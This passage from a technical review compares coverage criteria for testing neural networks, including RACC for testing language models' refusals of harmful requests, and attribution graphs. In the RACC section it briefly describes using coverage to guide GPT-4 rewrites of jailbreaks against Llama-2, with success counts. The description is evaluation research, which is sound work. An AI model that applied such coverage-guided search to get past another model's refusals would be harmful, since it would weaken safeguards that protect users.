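Their main example of a criterion without these properties is Neural Coverage. For a single neuron, its score is the variance of the activations, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and -10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and -5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The score falls by more than a third, even though the larger suite contains every test in the smaller one.

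The designers of Neural Coverage tried to fix this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the order matters.

| Order of the tests | Tests that count | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| +10, -10, +5, -5 | The first two | 100 |
| +5, -5, +10, -10 | All four | 62.5 |

Variance also has no upper limit, so the score can't be expressed as a percentage of the work done. Kim and colleagues point out that criteria with fixed thresholds or ranges avoid the first two problems by design.

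Sign-sign coverage has both of these properties. Once two tests in the suite cover a pair of neurons, the pair stays covered as more tests are added, and the order of the tests doesn't matter.

Importance-Driven Coverage and Neuron Path Coverage have them too, if the tester fixes the list of units first. Both lists depend on k-means, which usually starts from random centres, so two testers with the same training data could get different clusters and different scores for the same suite. Retraining the network also changes the lists. If coverage drops from 60% to 50% after retraining, the tester can't tell from the score whether the suite has become less thorough or the units have changed.

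Causal Coverage, as Ren and colleagues describe it, lacks the first property because added tests can remove an edge, and keeping every edge once found would make the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues say that none of the other criteria they examined fails in the way Neural Coverage does, and their overview includes Causal Coverage. They may be right if Ji and colleagues' software handles this differently. But having separate units to count isn't enough, because whether an edge counts depends on the whole suite, whereas a neuron counts once it passes its threshold on any one test.

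All four criteria have a nominal maximum of 100%, but the highest score a suite can reach is usually unknown, so the nominal maximum doesn't help a tester decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues note that full coverage is impractical for ordinary programs too, and they cite a textbook argument that impossible requirements are rare in practice. That argument doesn't seem to hold for these criteria. In the ten-neuron example for Neuron Path Coverage, at least 181 of a layer's 200 buckets had to stay empty.

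Kim and colleagues also recommend reporting each layer separately. When they broke down Neural Coverage by layer, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. Neuron Path Coverage avoids this by giving every layer the same number of buckets. Sign-sign coverage and Causal Coverage count pairs, so wide layers count for more. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs, so a suite that covered all of them but none of the 10,080 pairs between two smaller layers would still score 99%. Separate reports can make suites harder to rank, however, because one suite may do better on one layer and worse on another.

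### What a fair comparison needs

A criterion can have all three properties and still be useless for finding faults. Theory can't settle which criteria find more faults. Kim and colleagues expect that for most pairs of network criteria, neither subsumes the other. Even when one criterion subsumes another, it doesn't necessarily find more faults. The criteria therefore have to be compared by experiment, and several common experimental designs give misleading results.

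The most obvious problem is comparing test suites of different sizes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, measured k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%, so the first increase isn't good evidence that coverage responds to faults.

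Keeping all test suites the same size prevents larger suites from finding more faults just because they contain more tests, but it also hides a possible advantage of strict criteria, that they require more tests. It might be fairer to build a separate suite for each criterion, with as many tests as the criterion requires, and compare each with a random suite of the same size.

Programs that generate tests need a similar baseline, the same program with coverage guidance switched off, because the search method may explain the results. In Guo and colleagues' survey, 36 studies count the error-revealing inputs that a generator produced, but only eight examine what coverage guidance contributed. The survey also describes a 2019 study which found that high-coverage suites succeeded mostly because their inputs were generated adversarially.

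The errors should include ordinary mistakes as well as adversarial examples, but good classifiers make few ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues' digit classifier was 98.68% accurate, so a random suite of 1,000 ordinary images would contain about 13 errors, and usually between 6 and 20. With so little variation, a correlation would be hard to detect even for a good criterion. Across their nine pairs of networks and datasets, none of the seven criteria in the main study had a moderate or strong positive correlation with errors on suites of ordinary images. Replacing a fixed share of each suite with ordinary errors, as Xie and colleagues did, gives a clearer test.

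Generated images also have to be realistic, so Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, judged test suites by how natural the images looked and how evenly the predictions were spread, as well as by the defects they found. Kim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that increasing plain neuron coverage can make the images less natural and can coincide with worse fault detection.

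Finally, the experiment needs an independent way to tell which suite is better. The designers of Neural Coverage used diversity, assuming that CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images must be more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues showed that this depends on which 100 images are copied. They grouped the test images into 100 clusters by the activations the images produced, then made one set of copies from one image per cluster and another from 100 images in a single cluster. The first set produced activations nearly as varied as those from the original images. By a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the second set's activations were over 140 times as far from those of the full test set as the first set's were.

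Planted faults are a better standard. Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates mistakes developers make when building and training a network, to produce 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them. A version of the test set with small adversarial changes, none of which altered the original network's predictions, detected 46. Neural Coverage's designers had assumed that such a suite was weaker than the ordinary one. A difference of two faults is too small to show that it is stronger, but enough to show that the assumed ranking is unreliable. Real faults would be better still, but Kim and colleagues say the field has no comprehensive collection of them.

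### The independent evidence

Very few independent studies have tested the four criteria. Guo and colleagues summarize 19 empirical studies of coverage for neural networks without giving a separate result for any of the four. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), for example, shortlisted four recent criteria, including Importance-Driven Coverage and sign-sign coverage, but in the final selection step kept only the other two, both forms of surprise coverage.

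The independent result for sign-sign coverage comes from a small side experiment by Chen and colleagues, who left the criterion out of their main study because it takes too long to compute. They used a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10 and built 200 suites of 1,000 images, randomly mixing ordinary images with adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial examples was -0.54, so a tester who chose suites with higher coverage would have tended to get fewer adversarial examples. On the same network and attack, the seven criteria in the main study had correlations between -0.18 and 0.12.

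This result comes from one network and one attack, with no separate test on ordinary errors. The image pairs were also drawn at random, whereas Sun and colleagues intended the criterion for pairs they construct. As Kim and colleagues argue, an adversarial suite needn't have higher coverage than an ordinary one. The result counts against using sign-sign coverage to rank existing suites, but not necessarily against using it to generate tests.

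*Revisiting deep neural network test coverage from the test effectiveness perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests Importance-Driven Coverage more broadly. It is a later version of the same study, by the same five researchers and one more, so the two results aren't fully independent. It evaluates eight criteria on ten pairs of networks and datasets, including speech, text and driving, and keeps suite size constant. It measures whether coverage rises with the share of errors in a suite, with the number of classes in it, and with the share of errors when the suite covers only a tenth of the classes.

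| | Errors, all classes in the suite | Number of classes | Errors, a tenth of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-Driven Coverage | No positive correlation | Positive | Positive |
| Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage | No positive correlation | Positive | Positive |
| Surprise coverage | Positive | No clear positive correlation | Positive |

Importance-Driven Coverage shows the same pattern as two criteria that ignore importance. Its correlations might still be stronger than theirs, but selecting neurons by relevance didn't make coverage track errors in test suites that include all the classes, the kind most people would use to test a classifier.

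Yan and colleagues view the last column fairly positively and suggest generating tests from images of only a few classes. The pattern may have a simple explanation. In a suite of only cat images, an image that the network mistakes for a dog probably activates some neurons in ways typical of dogs, which no other image in the suite has done. In a suite with all ten classes, images of real dogs have already covered those units. If so, coverage in both cases mostly detects the variety of predicted classes, which a simple count of the predicted labels would also detect.

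Importance-Driven Coverage took much longer to compute than k-multisection coverage. For 10,000 images on a small digit classifier, its original software took 4,465.8 seconds. Yan and colleagues reduced this to 454 seconds, but k-multisection coverage took 3.4 seconds. Much of the gap may come from the software, since Xie and colleagues' own version took only about a second for 1,000 images on another small network.

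There seems to be no independent study of how well Neuron Path Coverage detects faults. The best comparison is still the one by Xie and colleagues, who designed the criterion. Ren and colleagues included Causal Coverage in their study of language models, but their discouraging figure is for several criteria combined. In *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at ordinary errors, which most studies neglect. Guo and colleagues report that this study found activation-based criteria less indicative of such errors than surprise coverage. That finding supports comparing tests with the training data, but it doesn't show whether relevance or causal inference helps.

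Even Yan and colleagues' study can't show the effect of importance alone, because Importance-Driven Coverage differs from k-multisection coverage both in selecting neurons and in counting combinations. A direct test would keep the combinations and change only the selection, using the six most relevant neurons in one version, the six most active in another and six random ones in a third. Testers could then use each version to choose suites of the same size and compare how many planted faults and ordinary errors the suites find. The same experiment would work for Neuron Path Coverage, with paths built from activation instead of relevance.

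## RACC, which covers only safety-related representations in a language model

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. This makes it hard to test with criteria built for networks that give each image one label. RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria), which came out in February 2026, measures only how thoroughly a set of prompts tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. It counts only the directions in the model's activations along which harmful prompts differ.

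### Why criteria for classifiers don't transfer

A language model computes separate activations for each token it writes, so a tester has to choose which ones to measure. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that in the three larger of their four models, neuron coverage distinguished attacks from paraphrased ordinary questions best at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Later tokens worked less well in those models, even though harmful answers often open with a few harmless words. Ren and colleagues, in their study of ordinary neuron coverage on language models, instead averaged activations over all input tokens. They found that guidance from three criteria together raised the share of generated inputs that caused errors only from 15.9% to 20.5%.

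A language model also has no fixed set of classes. Neuron Path Coverage sorts training images by predicted class, but sorting prompts by the model's next token would group unrelated prompts, because a word like "Sure" can begin the answer to almost any request.

Criteria that need a pass over the training data become impractical too. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for just 8,000 prompts, a sample they estimated at 0.0002% of the training data. They ruled out k-multisection coverage, surprise coverage and Neuron Path Coverage. They also ruled out Causal Coverage, which took hundreds of times as long to compute as neuron coverage.

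Most of a model's activity on a prompt has nothing to do with safety. A question about baking activates neurons that respond to food, grammar and the English language. The question may raise neuron coverage a good deal because it exercises new parts of the network, but it doesn't help a tester find out whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Three requirements

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start from three requirements for a safety criterion:

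- Paraphrases of prompts already in the suite shouldn't raise coverage.
- Harmless prompts shouldn't raise it either.
- Successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, should raise it more than other harmful prompts do.

The last requirement is open to the objection Kim and colleagues raised about adversarial images, because a hundred successful jailbreaks may all use the same trick.

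### From harmful prompts to directions

The tester first collects a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested. As the model reads each prompt, RACC records the model's hidden states in layers 15 to 18, near the middle. A hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers with which a layer represents the text. Wei and colleagues don't specify which token's hidden state they use.

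Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the calibration prompts differ most, the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most after that, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions. The score of a prompt x on direction j is

```
f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) - μ0)
```

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ0 is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and v_j is the direction, a vector of length 1. A score of zero means that the prompt is average for the calibration set in that respect.

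Keeping 64 directions is less selective than it sounds, because the 100 calibration prompts can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions. The paper also reports results for 128 directions, which is more than its default calibration set can provide, and doesn't explain how it obtained the extra ones.

### Single concepts and combinations

RACC consists of six criteria, each measuring the fraction of units that at least one test covers. Three deal with single directions, called "features" in the criteria's names, and three deal with combinations. The clusters are formed by k-means, which divides the calibration prompts into 32 groups based on their 64 scores.

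| Criterion | Unit | A test x covers the unit if | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Feature Coverage | Direction j | f_j(x) > 5 | 64 |
| Top-K Feature Coverage | Direction j | f_j(x) is among the two highest scores of x | 64 |
| Feature Intensity Coverage | One of ten score ranges of direction j | f_j(x) lies in the range | 640 |
| Semantic Cluster Coverage | Cluster m | m has the centre nearest to x | 32 |
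| Pairwise Concept Coverage | Directions i and j | f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5 | 2,016 |
| Cluster Boundary Coverage | Cluster m | m has the centre nearest to x, at a distance above 8 | 32 |

Counting pairs keeps the number of combinations manageable, as it did for DeepCT. RACC computes each criterion in all four layers and averages the results.

Suppose there were only three directions, A, B and C, and two prompts that score (6, 3, 1) and (3, 4, -7) on them. Only A ever exceeds 5, so Safety Feature Coverage is one third. Both prompts cover only the pair A and B, so Pairwise Concept Coverage is also one third. The second prompt's score of -7 on C doesn't count, although it is the furthest from zero. This is a problem because PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. A reversed C would describe the data equally well, but the -7 would become 7 and Safety Feature Coverage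 would double. Wei and colleagues describe the scores as magnitudes, so their software may ignore the sign.

Fixed thresholds also suit some models better than others. On Qwen-2.5-7b, the plain test suites already covered 99% to 100% of units under both Safety Feature Coverage and Pairwise Concept Coverage, leaving almost no room for coverage to increase. A variant, AdaRACC, sets the thresholds from the calibration scores, but the paper tests it only on Vicuna-7b.

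RACC adds little computation to running the model. Wei and colleagues give no timings, but say the only overhead is running the model once on each prompt. In Llama-2-7b, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so scoring a prompt takes 4 × 64 × 4,096, or about a million, multiplications, while the model performs roughly seven billion for each token it reads. Storing the scores of 8,000 prompts would take about 8 megabytes.

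### Results on altered test suites

The main experiments used three small open models from 2023 and 2024: Vicuna-7b, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-2.5-7b. The harmful prompts came from SorryBench, which has over 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands in ten categories. For comparison, Wei and colleagues computed the five neuron-level criteria that Zhou and colleagues had considered feasible, including plain neuron coverage and Neural Coverage.

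They started with a plain suite of harmful prompts and added the same number of new prompts, all of one kind. The table gives the percentage change in coverage, averaged over the three models and over the criteria in each group.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
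| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

RACC handles harmless prompts better than the neuron criteria do. When harmless prompts replaced part of the test suite instead of being added to it, RACC coverage fell by 4.90% and 9.57% on the two benchmarks, while coverage under the neuron criteria rose by 16.76% and 30.35%.

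But the neuron criteria may not have had a fair test. Basic neuron coverage was already 99% to 100% on the plain suites, so it could hardly rise. Zhou and colleagues had used the same threshold on Llama-2 with ordinary questions and measured 51% in one type of layer and 77% in the other. The large increases in the table come from other criteria, some of which started very low. One counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons. The plain suites produced only about five such patterns on ORBench, so four or five more raised coverage by 84%.

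Ordinary neuron coverage can also help with safety testing. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreaks for Llama-2 over five rounds, each time continuing from the rewrite that raised neuron coverage most. The last round produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they chose the rewrite at random.

The evidence that RACC favours jailbreaks is much weaker. For Vicuna on SorryBench, jailbreaks raised RACC by 7.63% and other harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. Wei and colleagues varied the settings and report that jailbreaks consistently raised the three single-direction criteria more than other harmful prompts did. But their figures for SorryBench show the reverse, with jailbreaks not ahead at any setting.

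Random variation may explain part of this. The paper reports three different values for the effect of adding paraphrases for Vicuna on SorryBench with default settings: +1.30%, +2.79% and +6.35%. The differences between these values are larger than many of the effects under study, and the paper gives no standard deviations.

A more convincing experiment kept the suite at 100 prompts and varied only the number of harm categories. Compared with two categories, RACC was 21% higher with five and 52% higher with ten, while the neuron criteria changed by -4% and +1%. RACC does seem to respond to variety among harmful prompts.

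Wei and colleagues also used coverage to choose tests from a pool in which half the prompts were harmless or paraphrases. When they selected half of this SorryBench pool, 74.7% of the prompts chosen by the single-direction criteria were useful, compared with 25.3% of those chosen by the neuron criteria. The neuron criteria therefore did worse than random selection, which would give about 50%. In a second pool, where 70% of the jailbreaks had failed, the single-direction criteria found 114 successful ones after half the pool was selected, and the neuron criteria found 89.

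A tester might not need coverage to remove harmless prompts, though. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three language models whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Wei and colleagues didn't include this baseline.

### Importance by association

RACC is only loosely importance-driven. The tester decides that harmful requests matter, and PCA finds directions associated with them. Unlike relevance, this method doesn't start from the model's output, so a prompt's score doesn't indicate whether the model refused it.

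Wei and colleagues don't intervene on the directions either. They describe them as "a coverage measurement space rather than a steering mechanism", where steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a direction. They support their choice of directions by citing earlier research on safety directions and by reading the prompts that score highest. Five of the first ten directions, for example, seem to correspond to deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. This shows that the directions track topics, but not that they affect whether the model refuses.

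The calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so PCA could miss harmfulness. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for topic, and the calibration prompts were (10, 1), (10, -1), (10, 3) and (10, -3). Subtracting the average turns every harmfulness value into zero, so PCA finds variation only in topic. A harmless prompt at (0, 3) would then get the same score as the harmful one at (10, 3). Real prompts vary in how harmful they are, so PCA would probably capture some of that variation, but its leading components are the directions in which the prompts vary most.

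The paper's examples suggest that this happens. The prompt that added most to Pairwise Concept Coverage is a question about how the model protects user data from hackers, and it covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs by itself. The prompt that added most to Cluster Boundary Coverage is an ordinary question about sexual wellbeing. Both seem harmless, although their topics also come up in harmful requests.

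Wording can mislead such methods, just as topic can. Wang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from their training datasets, but recognised at most 43.4% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar datasets. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless by replacing a few words while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts further, changing the structure too, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%.

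Unlike these probes, RACC finds its directions without labels, using PCA, but both methods depend on the same kind of hidden states. Zeming Wei is a lead author of both papers. *RACC* cites the earlier paper among studies showing that hidden states capture safety concepts distinctly, but that paper's main finding is a reason for caution about this claim. The harmless prompts in the RACC experiments came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that probably differ from the harmful prompts in both wording and topic. Harmless prompts structured like the harmful ones would be a harder test.

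An intervention would show whether the directions matter to the model's decision. A tester could replace h(x) with

```
h(x) - f_j(x) · v_j
```

which sets the prompt's score on direction j to zero, let the model continue from there, and check whether it still refuses. Doing the same with random directions would provide a baseline. Directions whose removal changed refusals could then stay on the list of coverage units.

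### Failures that don't resemble the calibration set

RACC is calibrated on known harmful prompts, so it may undervalue tests for harms that nobody thought to include. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm, then tested it on prompts from those categories and two others. Suites of 100 prompts from the other categories had 25% lower coverage than suites of the same size from the calibrated ones. They present this as a strength, concluding that RACC measures the specific concepts it was calibrated on. But a tester who had left fraud out of the calibration prompts would see low coverage from fraud tests and might discard them.

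Cluster Boundary Coverage fell by 43% in this experiment, the largest drop of the six criteria, even though it requires prompts that lie far from the centre of every known cluster. A likely reason is that it counts clusters rather than distances, so unfamiliar prompts that all fall nearest to the same few clusters cover only a few units, however far away they are. It also measures distance only along the 64 chosen directions, so it can miss a prompt that is unusual in some other way.

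Testers can add a new category to the calibration set once they know about it, and 100 prompts are easy to replace. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that coverage has the same gaps as the benchmarks it is based on, and they suggest extending RACC to new kinds of harm and other languages. Such additions don't help with failures that nobody has categorized yet. To look for those, a tester could reserve part of the suite for prompts chosen without RACC and judge them by the model's answers.

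## Attribution graphs, how they are built and what they leave out

RACC places a prompt among other harmful prompts but doesn't trace how the model processes it. An attribution graph starts from one token that the model produced and traces back through the layers to find which internal features contributed to it and how strongly those features influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses these graphs to explain single outputs, not to measure coverage, and credits Dunefsky and colleagues with the core of the method. Path coverage needs a record of the route that each run of a program took, and an attribution graph is a plausible substitute for that record in a language model.

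### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Neurons work poorly as graph nodes because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward layers using far more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, serve as the graph's nodes. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas.

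Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one:

```
features at layer L:            a(L) = JumpReLU( W_enc(L) · x(L) )
imitated output of layer L:     ŷ(L) = Σ_{K ≤ L}  W_dec(K→L) · a(K)
```

Here x(L) is the residual stream at layer L, W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(L) and the real output of the feed-forward part, plus a penalty for active features.

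Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced all of the research model's feed-forward layers, the network predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

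### Freezing what isn't linear

A replacement that agrees half the time can't explain a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they measure the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's imitation, and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their values from the real run. The attention patterns set how much each token draws on every earlier one, and the model uses the divisors to rescale the residual stream.

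The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, however poor the transcoder. Even a transcoder with no features would produce a match, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. Matching the output is therefore not evidence that the features are the right ones.

The reason for freezing so much is that only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition remain between one feature and the next. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

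```
A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_L  d(s,L)ᵀ · J(L→t) · e(t)
```

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt. The vector d(s,L) is what one unit of s adds to the residual stream at layer L, and e(t) is the direction that t reads. The matrix J(L→t) carries the addition from layer L to the token and layer of t, along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention.

This is gradient times activation, since w(s→t) is the rate at which the input to t changes with s. In most networks that score is only an estimate of a neuron's contribution. Here it is exact for the input to t, because the frozen model is linear up to that point. Suppose t receives edges from three nodes:

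- Feature P has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.5, so its edge is 5.
- Feature Q has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2, so its edge is 4.
- An error term contributes -1.

The input to t is 8, and removing P would lower it to exactly 3. But if t has a threshold of 4, its activation would drop from 8 to 0 instead of 3. Effects that pass through more than one feature are therefore approximate again.

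The nodes of the finished graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

### Pruning the graph

To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total entering its target, so that every node's incoming edges become shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of a node is the sum over all its paths to the output. If N is the matrix of shares, one matrix inversion gives all the influences:

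```
N + N² + N³ + ...  =  (I - N)⁻¹ - I
```

In the example, the shares entering t are 0.5 for P, 0.4 for Q and 0.1 for the error term. Suppose the output receives an edge of weight 4 from t and a direct edge of weight 1 from P. The shares entering the output are then 0.8 for t and 0.2 for P.

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of all influence |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.8 | 44% |
| P | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 33% |
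| Q | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 18% |
| Error term | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 4% |

The default setting keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, so t and P remain and Q and the error term are removed. A second step prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. The two steps usually leave about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

The calculation resembles layer-wise relevance propagation, which also passes shares backward from the output. But the calculation uses the sizes of the edges without their signs, so contributions that nearly cancel, such as 3 and -2.9, can't produce the enormous scores they do under relevance propagation. Ignoring the signs also means that a feature that worked against the output counts the same as one that supported it.

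Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and the choice strongly affects the graph. They give figures for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph, counting everything pruned as error.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
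|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A coverage criterion that counted nodes or paths would need one fixed threshold, much as Neuron Path Coverage needs a fixed α.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their opening example, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model continues with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

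Lindsey and colleagues calculated the graph for "Austin", looked at texts that activate each feature, and manually grouped features with related meanings. The word "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. Both groups feed features that promote saying "Austin", which raise the probability of that output. The graph therefore contains the intermediate step through Texas, as well as a shortcut that operates alongside the two steps.

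The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

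They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce "Sacramento". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly those where the new features didn't represent a US state.

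### How far the interventions confirm a graph

Part of the agreement in these experiments is automatic. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine how much one feature adds to the input of another, so inhibiting the Dallas features is almost certain to weaken the Texas features, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The informative results are the effects further along the chain and in the output.

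Experimenters also have some freedom in how they run each experiment. They usually change several features at once, try different ranges of layers, and use the range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so the experimenters push them to negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that each experiment captures only part of a mechanism.

The agreement can be coarse, as the prompt "36+59=" shows. Haiku's graph for it has one path that works out the last digit and others that work out the rough size of the answer. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the answer itself.

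Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in turn. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the ablation's effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This suggests that tracing influence through the graph provides information that activation alone doesn't. Gerasimou and colleagues and Xie and colleagues never compared their relevance scores with activation in this way.

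Across pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72. For some pairs, the two probably agreed automatically, for the reason given above.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew with every further layer. Long paths through a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, although long paths most resemble paths through a program.

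### Graphs built from neurons

Arora and colleagues trace circuits using graphs built from the model's own neurons, which need no transcoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites the work of Arora and colleagues among several alternatives to learned features.

The edge formula carries over to neurons with little change. Once attention and rescaling are frozen, the input to a neuron is a sum of contributions from the prompt and from earlier neurons. The sending neuron's activation replaces a(s), its outgoing weights replace d(s,L), and the receiving neuron's incoming weights replace e(t). The graph uses the model's own neurons rather than an approximation of them, so it has no error terms unless the tester drops the weaker neurons. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two sums together,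 so the tester has to decide how to divide the credit between them.

Ameisen and colleagues tried neurons as a baseline, ignoring those below an activation threshold. Both kinds of transcoder they tested scored substantially better, partly because their features were easier for language models to describe. The researchers still expected graphs made from raw neurons to be informative.

More recent work suggests that neurons are better units of analysis than they had seemed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Gospels. It seems to do two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but in both cases its output adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed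 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2026), also reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study networks directly without first untangling them.

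Neurons have a practical advantage for testing because they are part of the model, so two testers with the same model would have the same list of units. Two transcoders, however, can divide up the same computation differently.

### Unexplained errors and missing attention

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A tester can see from it that something influenced the output, but not what it was or where it came from. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the tokens of the prompt. The other 39% began at error terms. With a more basic transcoder that treats each layer separately, only 37% traced back to the prompt.

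Error terms can hide the mechanism behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled, mixed-case text to ask Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, and it refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They don't find this surprising, since the transcoder was trained on little text of that kind. Attribution graphs are likely to explain least about unusual prompts, which are often the ones that interest testers most.

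Larger transcoders leave smaller errors, with diminishing returns. The errors are easy to measure, so a tester would know which graphs to distrust.

Freezing attention leaves another gap, which doesn't show up in the error terms. The graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature that marks the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened when the model determined where to attend.

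If the model had wrongly chosen 1776, the graph would presumably have had the same form, with A in place of B. A criterion based on such graphs would barely distinguish the process behind the correct answer from the process behind the mistaken one. Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation made graphs essentially useless in many cases. They suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens involved, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

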